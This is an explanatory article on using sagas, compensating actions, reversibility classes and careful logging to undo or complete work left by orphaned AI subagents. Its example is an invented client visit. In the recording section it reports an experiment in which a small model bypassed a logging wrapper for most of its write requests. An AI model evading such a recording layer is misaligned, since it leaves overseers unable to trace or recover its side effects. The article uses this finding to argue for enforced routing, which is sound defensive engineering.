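# Sagas and compensating actions for undoing or completing an orphaned AI subagent's half-finished work

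## What an interrupted agent job leaves behind, and what a saga is

A saga is a long computing job split into steps that each take effect immediately. If the job stops before the end, prepared steps called compensating actions can cancel what was already done. Database researchers developed the idea in the 1980s, and designers of web services later adopted it. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which make bookings and payments and sometimes stop partway through.

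An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with a set of tools. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) defines tools as the external actions an agent can take. In a tool call, the model produces the name of a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software around the model sends the request to an external system, such as a hotel's booking system, and returns the answer. Whatever the call changes outside the agent is a side effect. Looking up a room price has no significant side effects, but booking the room does. The paper calls an agent's execution reliable only if it never leaves unintended side effects behind, whatever the outcome, which is hard to achieve once a payment has been made.

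For larger jobs, developers often have one agent, the orchestrator, plan the work and assign parts of it to other agents, its subagents. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, an orchestrator can have up to 16 subagents over the life of a job. If the orchestrator crashes or someone stops it, and it will not return, its subagents are orphaned. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for a recorder of agent runs, uses "orphan" in a similar sense, for a run whose parent's record has not arrived within a set time (24 hours by default). It keeps the orphan's record anyway, which preserves evidence of what the subagent did but does not undo or complete the bookings.

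### A client visit that stops at 14:00

In an invented example, an orchestrator assigns a subagent to arrange a client visit, which takes five steps in this order.

| Step | Price | Terms | State at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the hotel | 600 euros | 60 euros to cancel before 20:00 | Confirmed |
| 2. Book the flight | 900 euros | 700 euros refundable | Confirmed |
| 3. Pay the visa-service fee | 80 euros | Non-refundable | Request timed out |
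| 4. Reserve the hire car | 240 euros | | Not started |
| 5. Email the itinerary to the client | | | Not started |

At 14:00 the orchestrator is gone. The hotel and the airline don't know this, and both bookings stand. The visa fee request may have got lost on the way, the service may have taken the money but its reply got lost, or it may still be processing the payment. The subagent can't tell these cases apart, so the payment has an unknown outcome. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, even an HTTP error (the standard failure message of a web service) does not prove that nothing happened.

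Many agent systems can return an agent to a saved copy from before the trouble began, a feature called checkpointing or rewinding. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such systems in *Safe to Resume?* and sorted them by what they restore. Some restore the agent's conversation and its progress through the workflow, others restore the files it was working on, and the most thorough restore a whole virtual machine with its memory and running programs. None of them restores a remote service, a mailbox or a payment system. In their model, a rollback at time t_r to a checkpoint from an earlier time t_c combines the agent's state at t_c with the state of the outside world at t_r, and that combination may never have existed before.

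Suppose somebody restores the subagent to its state at noon, before it had booked anything. The room is still reserved, but the subagent has no record of reserving it and will probably book another. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem with a cloud credential, a kind of password for programs. An agent requests one, crashes before recording its identifier, rolls back and requests another. It then manages the new credential while the old one stays active and untracked. They call this an orphaned effect.

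Makers of agent software acknowledge that rewinding a session does not undo everything the agent did. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), rewinding removes the later exchanges from what the model receives next, but developers are responsible for restoring any external systems, according to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*. Even on the local disk, the rewind function of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is incomplete. It undoes edits that the main agent made with the file-editing tools, but not changes made through shell commands or, in most cases, edits made by subagents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's memory from its external commitments. It classifies a half-completed purchase as an external commitment that must be traceable to the internal record that authorized it.

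So the hotel booking remains unless someone sends the hotel a cancellation. The cancellation is a new action with its own price and deadline, and someone must have identified it as the way to undo the booking.

### The proposal of 1987

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), a Princeton technical report, starts from a database performance problem. A transaction is a group of database operations that the system treats as atomic, meaning that either all of them take effect or none does. To achieve this, the database usually locks every object the transaction touches until the transaction commits, which makes its changes final. This causes little trouble when the transaction takes milliseconds. But some transactions run for hours or days because they process a lot of data or wait for a person to type something, and everyone else who needs the same records has to wait too.

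Long transactions are also more likely to deadlock, which means they get stuck waiting for each other's locks. Garcia-Molina and Salem cite an analysis by the database researcher Jim Gray in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of the number of objects a transaction accesses, so doubling that number would cause sixteen times as many deadlocks. A job that runs all day is also more likely to be interrupted by a crash.

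Garcia-Molina and Salem saw no general solution to the delays that long transactions cause. Whatever mechanism replaces locks, a transaction that needs objects used by a long transaction cannot commit before the long one does. They instead proposed relaxing atomicity for jobs that can tolerate it. In their example, a customer books seats on several flights and pauses after each booking. Once the customer has a seat on the first flight, there is no reason to stop other people from booking that flight. But if five bookings ran as unrelated transactions, a crash could leave the customer with only three of the five seats, and the system would treat the job as complete.

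Their answer lies between the two. A saga is a long transaction that a programmer can break into sub-transactions T1, T2, …, Tn, which the database may interleave in any way with other people's transactions. Each sub-transaction is atomic. The saga as a whole is not, yet its parts belong together, and if only some of them run, the system has to make amends. For this the programmer supplies compensating transactions C1, C2, …, Cn-1. The system can then guarantee that one of two sequences will run. Either the saga completes:

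T1, T2, …, Tn

or the system undoes what it had completed:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, for some j with 0 ≤ j < n.

Here, j is the number of steps that had committed when the saga was interrupted. If j is 0, there is nothing to undo. The value of j is always less than n because a saga is finished once its last step commits, which is also why Tn needs no compensation. Committed steps are undone in reverse order.

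In the client visit, n is 5. If the crash had come between the flight booking and the visa payment, j would be 2 and the whole sequence would be book hotel, book flight, cancel flight, cancel hotel. But it came during the visa payment, and nobody can say whether j is 2 or 3. The 1987 design resolves this doubt because, after a crash, the database first settles every pending transaction, either committing it or using the old values in its log to abort it. Only then does the saga software look for the last completed step. A company can't settle a transaction inside the visa service's computers this way. The guarantee depends on knowing j, and for an agent that works through other firms' systems, finding j can be a large part of the recovery.

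### Why undoing is not restoring

Garcia-Molina and Salem say that a compensating transaction undoes a step "from a semantic point of view" and need not restore the database's earlier state. Their airline case shows why it often must not. For example, a flight might have 120 reservations before T1 adds one, and another customer might book while the saga is still running, which makes 122. If the saga then fails, C1 has to cancel the seat T1 reserved. Writing back the old value of 120 would also erase the other customer's reservation, so C1 has to subtract one from the current count, leaving 121, and perhaps run some checks. Similarly, if an agent has added rows to a shared travel spreadsheet, restoring yesterday's copy of the file would also delete what colleagues have entered since.

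A compensating action can succeed and still leave some effects in place, called its residue. If someone cancels the client visit in time, the hotel still keeps 60 euros and the airline keeps 200. A message that somebody has already read is also residue. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* adds that compensation is itself an operation that needs permission and can fail.

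### Going back, going forward, and sending a request twice

Backward recovery undoes the completed steps of an interrupted saga, while forward recovery carries out the missing ones. For the client visit, backward recovery means cancelling the flight and the hotel, and forward recovery means paying the visa fee, reserving the car and writing to the client. The better choice depends on the fees and the time left.

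Backward recovery needs the compensating transactions. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, forward recovery needs a reliable copy of the code for the missing steps and a save-point, which is a stored state of the running program from which it can restart. A system can also combine the two. Suppose a saga runs T1 and T2, takes a save-point, runs T3 and crashes during T4. The system aborts T4, runs C3 to return to the save-point, and then goes forward again from T3.

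If the system takes a save-point before every step and nobody may cancel the saga, the saga needs no compensating actions. This suits a job that can always continue, such as computing interest on all of a bank's accounts. This approach assumes that every step will succeed if the system retries it often enough, which may not be true of steps that depend on the outside world, such as booking a hire car when none are left.

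Retrying is also risky, because if the visa service did take the 80 euros and someone sends the request again, the company may pay 160. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with the request. The receiver stores the key with the outcome, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored outcome instead of carrying out the operation again. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites an earlier research system, RIFL, that works on this principle, with a stable identity for each request and a lasting record of its completion. If the visa service doesn't keep a record of keys, the caller can't make up for that by keeping careful records of its own.

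The caller also has to send the same key again, which a language model may not do. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer through a simulated bank that recognized duplicates by their reference number, then restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The payment went through twice in all 10 trials, and in none of 10 runs without a restore. The restored agent had made up a new reference number, so the bank treated its request as a new transfer. The experiment was small and used a single model, but the cause is general. A conventional program that restarts from a saved state can send exactly what it sent before, whereas a language model writes its request again from scratch. The key therefore has to come from storage that outlasts the agent.

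If it is unclear whether the visa fee was paid, resending the request with a properly stored key ensures that the company has paid it once. This works if the trip is going ahead, but if the trip is being cancelled, resending may buy a non-refundable service that the company no longer needs.

### What other people see in the meantime

An atomic transaction hides its unfinished work from everyone else, which is called isolation. A saga lacks isolation because each step is final as soon as it commits, so other users and other sagas can see the intermediate states. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud services, lists the errors that can follow. One program may read data that another saga has changed but not finished with (a dirty read), or overwrite a change without taking it into account (a lost update).

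In the client visit example, the booking immediately leaves the hotel with one fewer room to offer. The hotel may turn a guest away that afternoon, and cancelling the booking by evening does not bring that guest back.

Good design can make the intermediate states less harmful. In one of Garcia-Molina and Salem's examples, a job withdraws money from one account in its first step, holds the amount in a local variable, and pays it into another account in its third step. An audit that runs in between finds money missing. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend recording the sum in the database as funds in transit, so that anyone can account for it. A booking reference that exists only in an agent's conversation is much like that local variable, because the room is booked but nobody else can connect the booking to a job.

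### Who keeps track

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, a component of the database tracks each saga by writing every saga command to a log before acting on it. For databases without such a component, they described a separate background program that the operating system restarts after a crash. In both designs, the program that runs the compensations is separate from the application that requested the saga. This program is called a coordinator. Microsoft calls it an orchestrator, which is easy to confuse with the planning agent. Keeping the coordinator separate from the planning agent is very important for orphaned subagents, because if one program did both jobs, a crash that stopped the planning would stop the recovery too.

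A saga can also run without a coordinator. In what Microsoft calls choreography, each service announces what it has done, and the other services react with their own next step or compensation. No single program's failure then stops everything, but developers find it harder to follow which service responds to what. Choreography suits services that one organization has built to work together. An unrelated hotel, airline and visa agency will not react to each other's messages, so a job like the client visit more or less requires a coordinator.

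However, a coordinator can only run code that already exists. The 1987 design assumes that programmers have written each step and its compensation by the time the step commits, and that this code survives the crash in safe storage. That was reasonable for airline bookings in a database, but many agents choose their steps as they go. In the common ReAct pattern, the model picks an action, looks at the result and then picks the next action. Perera and colleagues argue that a developer cannot write recovery code for such an agent in advance, because the developer would have to anticipate every path the agent might take. The right order for undoing steps also depends on the path, because other agents may already have acted on what the failed one produced.

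Someone who reads the subagent's tool calls at five past two will find two confirmations and a timeout. The remaining steps, the hire car (T4) and the email (T5), may be recorded only in the conversation of an orchestrator that is gone. In that case, whoever is recovering the job doesn't know how many steps it had (n) or what T4 and T5 were. They have the compensating actions C1 and C2 only if the hotel and the airline offer a way to cancel.

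## Before the run: sorting actions by whether they can be undone, and ordering them

An agent's developers usually know which tools it can call, so they can plan recovery for each tool in advance, even though they can't do so for a whole run that the agent improvises. For example, a hotel's cancellation terms are the same however the agent arrives at the booking. For each tool, the developers need to find out whether anyone could restore the exact previous state. If not, they look for a compensating action and note what it costs, how long it remains available and who may carry it out.

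These notes have to be specific enough for a stranger to act on. For a hotel booking, a usable entry includes the cancellation request and the booking reference it needs, the 60-euro fee, the 20:00 deadline and the accounts from which the hotel accepts a cancellation. The word "cancellable" alone is not much help to someone who finds the booking at 19:30. If the developers find no compensating action, they should record that too, because it affects when the agent should call the tool.

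### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a common scale for such notes, called Reversibility Classes. A class describes the effects of a call that succeeds as requested. The examples in this table are illustrations, mostly from the client visit.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Look up a room price | Act freely |
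| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Book the hotel | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Withdraw a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Email the client | Never act without authorization |

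R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, through a version history or a copy made beforehand. Whoever restores that state must already have the authority to write it back without anyone's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may contain the complete earlier state, but that meets only the first condition. A hotel booking can't be R1 because the hotel has received it. Most of what an agent changes at other companies is therefore R2 at best.

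The condition about authority matters a lot for orphaned subagents. Waghmare and Sufi rate each call for a particular party, the principal, with the permissions it already has, but a different party may do the restoring after a crash. If only the orchestrator's account could edit the shared travel spreadsheet, an edit that was R1 for the orchestrator would become R3 for a recoverer who first has to ask an administrator for access. Developers preparing for a crash should rate each tool for the likely recoverer as well as for the agent that will call it.

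A tool's class can also depend on its inputs. A database tool, for example, may read a row or delete a table. Waghmare and Sufi start from the tool's broadest effect and lower the class only for narrowly defined inputs. They don't treat a query as harmless just because it begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, since functions inside it may have other effects. Their software classifies calls it doesn't recognize as R4. A system can lower a file edit to R1 by saving a copy of the file and confirming the copy before the edit.

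### How real tools score

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a widely used standard through which agents find and call tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers them. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools with the help of an AI system, rating 148 and leaving two unrated for lack of evidence.

| Class | Tools in the registry | Tools in the review sample | Ratings after review |
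|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 29 |
| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 2 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 18 | 26 |
| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 26 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 65 |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, the registry puts 115 in R4 and 18 in R2, the compensable steps that sagas were designed for. R2 therefore covers about 9% of the 203, and adding the restorable ones brings the share to about a quarter. Waghmare and Sufi prepared these draft labels with AI assistance. Each label describes the tool's broadest effect, so a particular call may be easier to undo than its label suggests.

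In the review, 75 of the 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry. Waghmare and Sufi warn that this figure neither estimates the registry's accuracy nor proves the scale invalid. Sufi is a co-author of the registry study, and he approved the AI's proposed ratings for 139 of the tools in batches. Some of those proposals were wrong, such as an R0 rating for a browser search tool that has an option to write its results to a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so its match rate may not hold for the whole registry.

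Of the 73 ratings that differed from the registry's, 67 were higher, and at most two of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept that label. The differences came partly from different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it. These are two of the three conditions for exact restoration, so a developer who wants to mark a tool as restorable should check them with particular care.

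Asking a person before every R2, R3 or R4 call takes a lot of their time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack, and their software, which also watches for data leaks, would have stopped to ask 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A cruder rule that separates only reading from writing would have asked 1,895 times. The replay didn't include a pre-approved budget for R2 actions, and having one might have lowered the number. On this evidence, the classes don't reduce interruptions, and their value for recovery is in the terms they make developers write down.

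### Compensatable steps, the pivot and retriable steps

Ordering the steps requires more than knowing which ones can be undone. In the early 1990s, database researchers studied ordering for jobs that spanned several independently run databases. In 1990, Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues proposed a model in which a transaction could include steps both with and without a compensation. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, used both compensation and retrying for recovery. Their protocol also avoided a weakness of standard two-phase commit called blocking, where one database can get stuck waiting for a message about whether the others will commit.

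*Ensuring Relaxed Atomicity for Flexible Transactions in Multidatabase Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bukhres, 1993) continued this line of work, which divides steps into three kinds. A compensatable step has a later action that cancels its effect. A retriable step will eventually succeed if the system keeps trying. A pivot is neither, so it may fail permanently, and it can't be undone if it succeeds. Microsoft's guide to the saga pattern still uses this division.

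The ordering rule follows from what can go wrong at the pivot. If the pivot fails, the system has to undo everything before it, so every earlier step must be compensatable. If it succeeds, the job can no longer go back and has to finish, so every later step must be retriable. A saga can't safely contain two pivots, because the second might fail after the first had succeeded, and then the job could neither go back nor finish. The safe order is therefore:

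compensatable steps → pivot → retriable steps

A step that is both compensatable and retriable can go on either side of the pivot. If a job needs two pivots, such as buying two non-refundable tickets, the second needs a substitute that is sure to work. Elmagarmid and colleagues relied on the fact that more than one database system can often do the same job. Similarly, an open train ticket might replace a seat on a sold-out flight.

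For the client visit, suppose that the company can cancel the hire car free of charge until the day before collection. The rule then gives this order:

| Step | Loss if cancelled | Can it fail for good? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the hire car | None | Yes, if no cars are left | Compensatable |
| 2. Book the hotel | 60 euros, before 20:00 | Yes, if it is full | Compensatable |
| 3. Book the flight | 200 euros | Yes, if it is full | Compensatable |
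| 4. Pay the visa-service fee | 80 euros, the whole fee | Yes, if the service refuses the payment | Pivot |
| 5. Email the itinerary | No way to recall it | No, given a working address | Retriable |

In the interrupted run, the car booking came after the visa payment. If there had been no cars left, the company would have paid a nonrefundable 80 euros for a trip it could not complete as planned. The visa payment and the email are both irreversible, but they belong at different points in the order because only the payment can fail permanently. The tool list therefore needs a column for permanent failure as well as one for reversibility.

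The email goes last because it has to contain the details of the other bookings, the agent can send it again later if the mail server is down, and the client will act on it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a supplier who reacts to an offer before the sender withdraws it, and withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the supplier's reaction. Similarly, if the client moves a board meeting to fit the flight times, a correction by email doesn't move the meeting back.

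The order of the compensatable steps also affects the cost. Say there is a one in ten chance that no car is available. In the original order, the company would discover this after paying for the visa, and would lose 260 euros in cancellations plus the 80-euro visa fee. That averages 34 euros per trip. Trying to book the car just before paying for the visa lowers the average to 26 euros, and trying it first lowers it to zero.

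More generally, let c be the loss from cancelling a step and p the chance that the step fails, and assume that failures are independent. If step a comes directly before step b, the company loses c_a when a succeeds and b fails, an average loss of (1 − p_a) p_b c_a. The average loss in the opposite order is (1 − p_b) p_a c_b. The steps should therefore run in increasing order of c(1 − p)/p. If the hotel and the flight are equally likely to be full, the hotel goes first because it is cheaper to cancel. But if the flight is full one time in five and the hotel one time in fifty, the flight should go first, even though cancelling it costs more than three times as much.

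This protection lasts only until 20:00, after which the hotel is no longer compensatable under the agreed cancellation terms. The agent therefore has to pay the visa fee or give up the trip before then.

The rule assumes that someone knows the steps in advance. If the agent improvises, software between it and its tools could still apply the rule. Before the first call that can't be undone, the software could require the agent to list the remaining steps, and refuse the call if any of them might fail permanently. This only works if the list is complete. If the agent leaves the hire car off, the software will allow the visa payment even though the car booking might still fail.

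### Holding an action back

An agent can sometimes delay an action until the rest of the job is settled. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a 1,500-euro budget that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Each call succeeds, but together the bookings exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but is left with a non-refundable flight.

Quotes would have prevented this, because the agent could have added up the two prices before buying anything. Another option is an expiring hold, in which the seller reserves the seat or room for a limited time, much as a card authorization reserves money. Expiring holds are particularly useful for orphaned subagents because the seller releases the reservation even if no one who knew about the job is left to cancel it.

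Where the seller offers neither, the agent's own software can queue a request and send it at the end, as the research systems Atomix and Cordon do. If the orchestrator crashes before then, none of the queued requests will have been sent. But the queue doesn't remove the limit of one pivot. If it contains irreversible requests to several services, a crash while the software is sending them can leave some sent and others not. Trofimov and Novikov argue that software above the tools can't in general prevent this. The services would have to coordinate, each first guaranteeing that it can carry out its request and then waiting for a common signal to do so.

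In some jobs, the agent can't hold back because it has to act to learn what it needs to know. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user and can't find out how the other side will react to an offer without sending one. An agent bargaining with the hotel over a group rate can make its offer subject to approval, so that the company isn't bound if the hotel accepts. But the hotel still learns what the company is prepared to pay, and withdrawing the offer doesn't change that.

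### Whether a better planner can avoid the cost

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that when a completed action conflicts with a new request, the cost depends on whether the action can be undone, and a better planner, prompt or model won't reduce it. The paper calls this the irreversibility cost principle. It studies users who change their request while the agent is working, but the reasoning also applies to a company that abandons a trip after a crash. The paper sorts actions into four classes, much like the Reversibility Classes. If the action changed nothing, the agent has nothing to undo. If it has an exact inverse, the agent only has to run that inverse. If it has only a compensation, some cost is unavoidable, and if it has neither, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request.

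Zhai and colleagues say that their proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes. The proof is correct, but it concerns actions that the agent has already taken. A planner has choices before then, as Zhai and colleagues accept when they list deferring irreversible steps among the ways to reduce the cost. They present this as a change to the tools, but booking the hire car before paying the visa fee only requires a different plan.

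A planner can also pick another tool or another product. If the airline sold a fully refundable ticket for 930 euros, the company would always pay 30 euros more but would save 200 euros whenever it cancelled. The refundable ticket would be worth buying if the chance of cancelling were above 15%.

The same study's results support this reading. Zhai and colleagues ran the language model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as arranging travel, with the same tools and 144 runs for each way of handling a changed request. An agent that undid everything and started again made 3.44 compensating or inverting calls per run, while one that went back only to the first conflicting action made 0.78. A third agent, which knew about the change from the start, made none and produced the best results. A real planner can't know about a change in advance, but if it considers one likely, it can postpone the bookings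 that would be affected.

Zhai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of hard-to-undo calls in a run from the share of available tools whose actions are hard to undo. If half of the tools are of this kind, they expect at least half of the calls to be hard to undo. This doesn't follow unless the agent uses its tools about equally often. A travel agent might have ten tools, five of which book, pay or send. For a run of 40 calls, the bound would be 20, but the client visit needs only five hard-to-undo calls, and the other 35 could be searches.

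Their argument is strongest where no alternative exists. If the company has to use this visa service and the 80-euro fee is non-refundable, a planner can lower the chance of wasting the money by paying as late as possible.

### What tools declare today

A planner choosing between tools in this way needs to know their terms, but tools come with very little of this information. An MCP server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. readOnlyHint indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged, destructiveHint whether its changes may be destructive, idempotentHint whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe, and openWorldHint whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a server gives no hints, clients should assume the worst on all four. They should also distrust hints from any server they have no reason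 to trust, since a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

None of the four hints indicates whether an action can be undone. The Model Context Protocol developer documentation contrasts destructive tools with tools that only add things. A server can therefore truthfully mark a hotel booking as non-destructive, because it only adds a reservation, even though cancelling it costs 60 euros. It can mark sending an email the same way, although a sent email can't be recalled.

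Trofimov and Novikov counted how often servers use the hints. On 27 July 2026 they requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers in the official MCP registry that had a remote address, without calling any tool. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and together they listed 98,291. One publisher, pipeworx-io, accounted for 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and set all four hints on every one, which distorts the totals.

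| Share of tools | All 98,291 | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Labelled read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| destructiveHint set on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Labelled destructive, where that hint applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

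Without that publisher, nearly half of the tools have no hints. Because destructiveHint has no meaning for a tool that only reads, it gives usable information about roughly one tool in eight in either count. The census covers only what servers declare, so some tools may handle repeats or cancellations better than their hints suggest. It also leaves out servers that run only on a user's own machine.

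Even a tool with all four hints gives a recoverer no compensating action, because the hints can't specify one, or its price and deadline. A newer experimental feature, tasks, lets a client follow a long operation and ask the server to cancel it, but as Trofimov and Novikov point out, cancelling doesn't undo what the server has already done. Waghmare and Sufi found the same gap when they translated the hints into their classes, since no combination of hints produces R2. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 came out in a different class from the registry's draft label, including all 13 that the registry had labeled R2.

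The five proposals for more hints that the Model Context Protocol blog listed in March 2026 mostly concern trust, secrets and sensitive data, and the protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, doesn't mention compensation among its open questions. According to MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post by a software vendor, one discussion proposed a reversibleHint for tools whose effects can be undone. That would be an improvement, but a recoverer would still have to find out which call undoes the effect, what it costs and how long it remains possible.

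MCP's hint system may not suit compensating actions. The protocol's maintainers want hints to stay useful even when some servers get them wrong, and they think information that must be true to be useful belongs in a contract that software enforces. If a cancellation entry is false, a recoverer who relies on it may not find out until the hotel refuses the request. For now, an organization that runs both the agent and the server can put the cancellation call, its fee and its deadline in `_meta`, a field that MCP leaves open for private use. Off-the-shelf clients will ignore entries they don't recognize. For a hotel or an airline, the developers have to read the terms and write the entries themselves.

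## Recording enough for someone else to recover the job

Whoever recovers the job can learn how to cancel a flight from the developer's notes on the tool, but they also need to know that the subagent booked one, under which reference, and why. That record has to exist before the subagent crashes, because afterwards there may be nobody to ask.

### Saving the undo programs

Garcia-Molina and Salem dealt with a version of this problem in 1987 under the heading "Saving code reliably". After a crash, an ordinary database can undo an unfinished transaction from the old values in its log, without the program that was running it. A saga needs its programs to recover, so if the crash destroys them, nobody can undo or finish the saga.

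Administrators could keep backup copies of the saga programs, as they already did for the database software. Garcia-Molina and Salem thought this might be enough if trusted programmers wrote the sagas and rarely changed them. Otherwise, they preferred to store the programs in the database, which recovers its own contents after a crash. The saga's first step can store every program that might be needed later, in which case its compensation, C1, only has to delete them. Alternatively, the saga can store each compensating program Ci just before its step Ti commits, which is slightly more complicated but avoids storing unnecessary programs. Either way, when a step ends, the application gives the system the name of the compensating program and its inputs, such as the flight and the passenger.

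An agent that improvises can't store everything in the first step, because the later steps aren't known yet. It can store each step's compensation just before taking that step, which is enough for backward recovery. Forward recovery is harder. In the client visit, the program for "reserve a hire car" may be only a sentence in the orchestrator's context, the text that the model receives with each call.

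Running the model again may produce a different plan. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026), which describes a system built at Meta, explains why standard recovery methods don't fit agents. A database log relies on structured operations with a known way to undo or redo them. A checkpoint leaves out most of an agent's environment. Durable workflow engines, which replay recorded results after a crash, need a developer to define the possible steps and their compensations in advance.

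### What a crash destroys

How much a recoverer can reconstruct depends on where the information was kept. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes each task by its footprint, which is everything the task reads and writes, and divides the footprint into three scopes.

| Scope | Examples | Who can observe it | Can it be reverted? | Can it be reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
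| Agent-local | Context, tool calls, unsaved work | Only the agent | Yes, from a sandbox or snapshot | Files yes, context no |
| Orchestration | Task list, task status, idempotency keys | The orchestrator | Yes | Yes, from its log |
| External | Bookings, payments, databases | Everyone with access | If staged; otherwise only by compensation | Only if the operation is idempotent |

Their example of losing agent-local state is a coding agent that crashes after weighing several possible edits but before making any. The code is undamaged, but the agent's reasoning is lost, and its replacement has to start again.

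In the middle row, Mraz and colleagues use "orchestrator" to mean a conventional program that dispatches tasks and keeps a log, much like a coordinator. A separate agent makes the plan in their design. If a language model does both jobs, the task list is part of its context and belongs in the top row instead, with the state that nobody can reproduce. An orchestrator should therefore write its list of steps to an external store before it starts a subagent, and update the list whenever the plan changes.

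Mraz and colleagues propose logging every model output and tool response, so a restarted task can reuse the recorded results up to the point of failure. They also propose a ledger of compensations for effects that the system can't roll back, and would let a fresh agent take over from the recorded footprint. The proposal is a research agenda, and their experiments concern conflicts between coding agents working in parallel, so they don't show how well such a log supports recovery.

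*AgentRewind* (2026) implements the replay. It stores one record per model call, with the messages, settings and response, and one per tool call, with the arguments and the returned value or error. During recovery, the software returns the stored results instead of calling the model or tools again, so the earlier side effects don't happen twice. Calls from the restart point on run live. A restored subagent would have the records of the hotel and the flight, but the model would have to decide again what to do next. The hire car would be in the log only if an agent had already written it down.

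### Intention, request, receipt

For each side effect, the software around the agent should do three things in this order:

1. Record the intention, with the full request and the way to undo it.
2. Send the request.
3. Record the receipt, meaning the provider's answer.

Acting first and logging afterwards is worse, because if the process dies between the two, the log has no record of the booking and a reader will assume there isn't one. In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) makes the same criticism of logs that an agent's process writes alongside its actions.

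With the intention recorded first, a crash during the flight booking can leave the log in these states.

| When the crash happens | What is in the log | What a reader can conclude | What the reader can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software records the intention | Nothing about the flight | No request went out | Whether the agent had chosen a flight |
| Before it sends the request | Intention | The agent meant to book this flight | Whether the request went out |
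| Before the airline acts on the request | Intention | The same | Whether the airline has the request and may still act on it |
| After the airline books, before the software records the receipt | Intention | The same | Whether a booking exists, and its reference |
| After the software records the receipt | Intention and receipt | The airline confirmed the booking | Whether the booking still stands |

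Three different situations can leave the same log. Careful logging can't fully distinguish them because acting in the world and recording the result are separate operations, and a crash can happen between them, as *L3M* (2026) acknowledges about its own runtime. At best, the log can show that the outcome is unknown, so that the recoverer checks with the airline.

The software can narrow the gap by adding a mark just before it starts to send a request. If a recorded intention has no mark, the request was never sent. *Agent libOS* lets recovery abandon a request that provably wasn't dispatched, but treats the outcome as unknown once sending may have begun. This distinction saves work during recovery. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested a harness, the program that runs an agent's tools and stores its conversation. After a crash, the harness labelled interrupted calls "outcome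 unknown, check before repeating", but it gave calls that had never started the same label, so whoever recovered the job would have to check those too.

The top row of the table holds only if every request passes through the logging software. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) gave a small local model a wrapper that it was supposed to use for all its changes. The model sent 503 of 823 write requests around the wrapper. When the software rejected direct writes, none of the 184 write requests in that condition got around it. So telling the agent to log its actions isn't enough. Its only route to the airline should be through the logging software.

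A receipt also has to come from the provider. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in three runs, and each time the harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. A harness that stops waiting for the airline should record that it stopped waiting and mark the outcome as unknown. The receipt should also preserve the difference between "request accepted" and "ticket issued", since an accepted request doesn't confirm that the ticket was issued.

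Joshi's harness hands each log entry to the operating system, which protects the entry if the process dies but not if the power fails. Forcing the entry onto the disk protects against both but takes longer. A crash can also cut off the last line of the log, so the program that reads the log has to skip the fragment and keep the complete entries.

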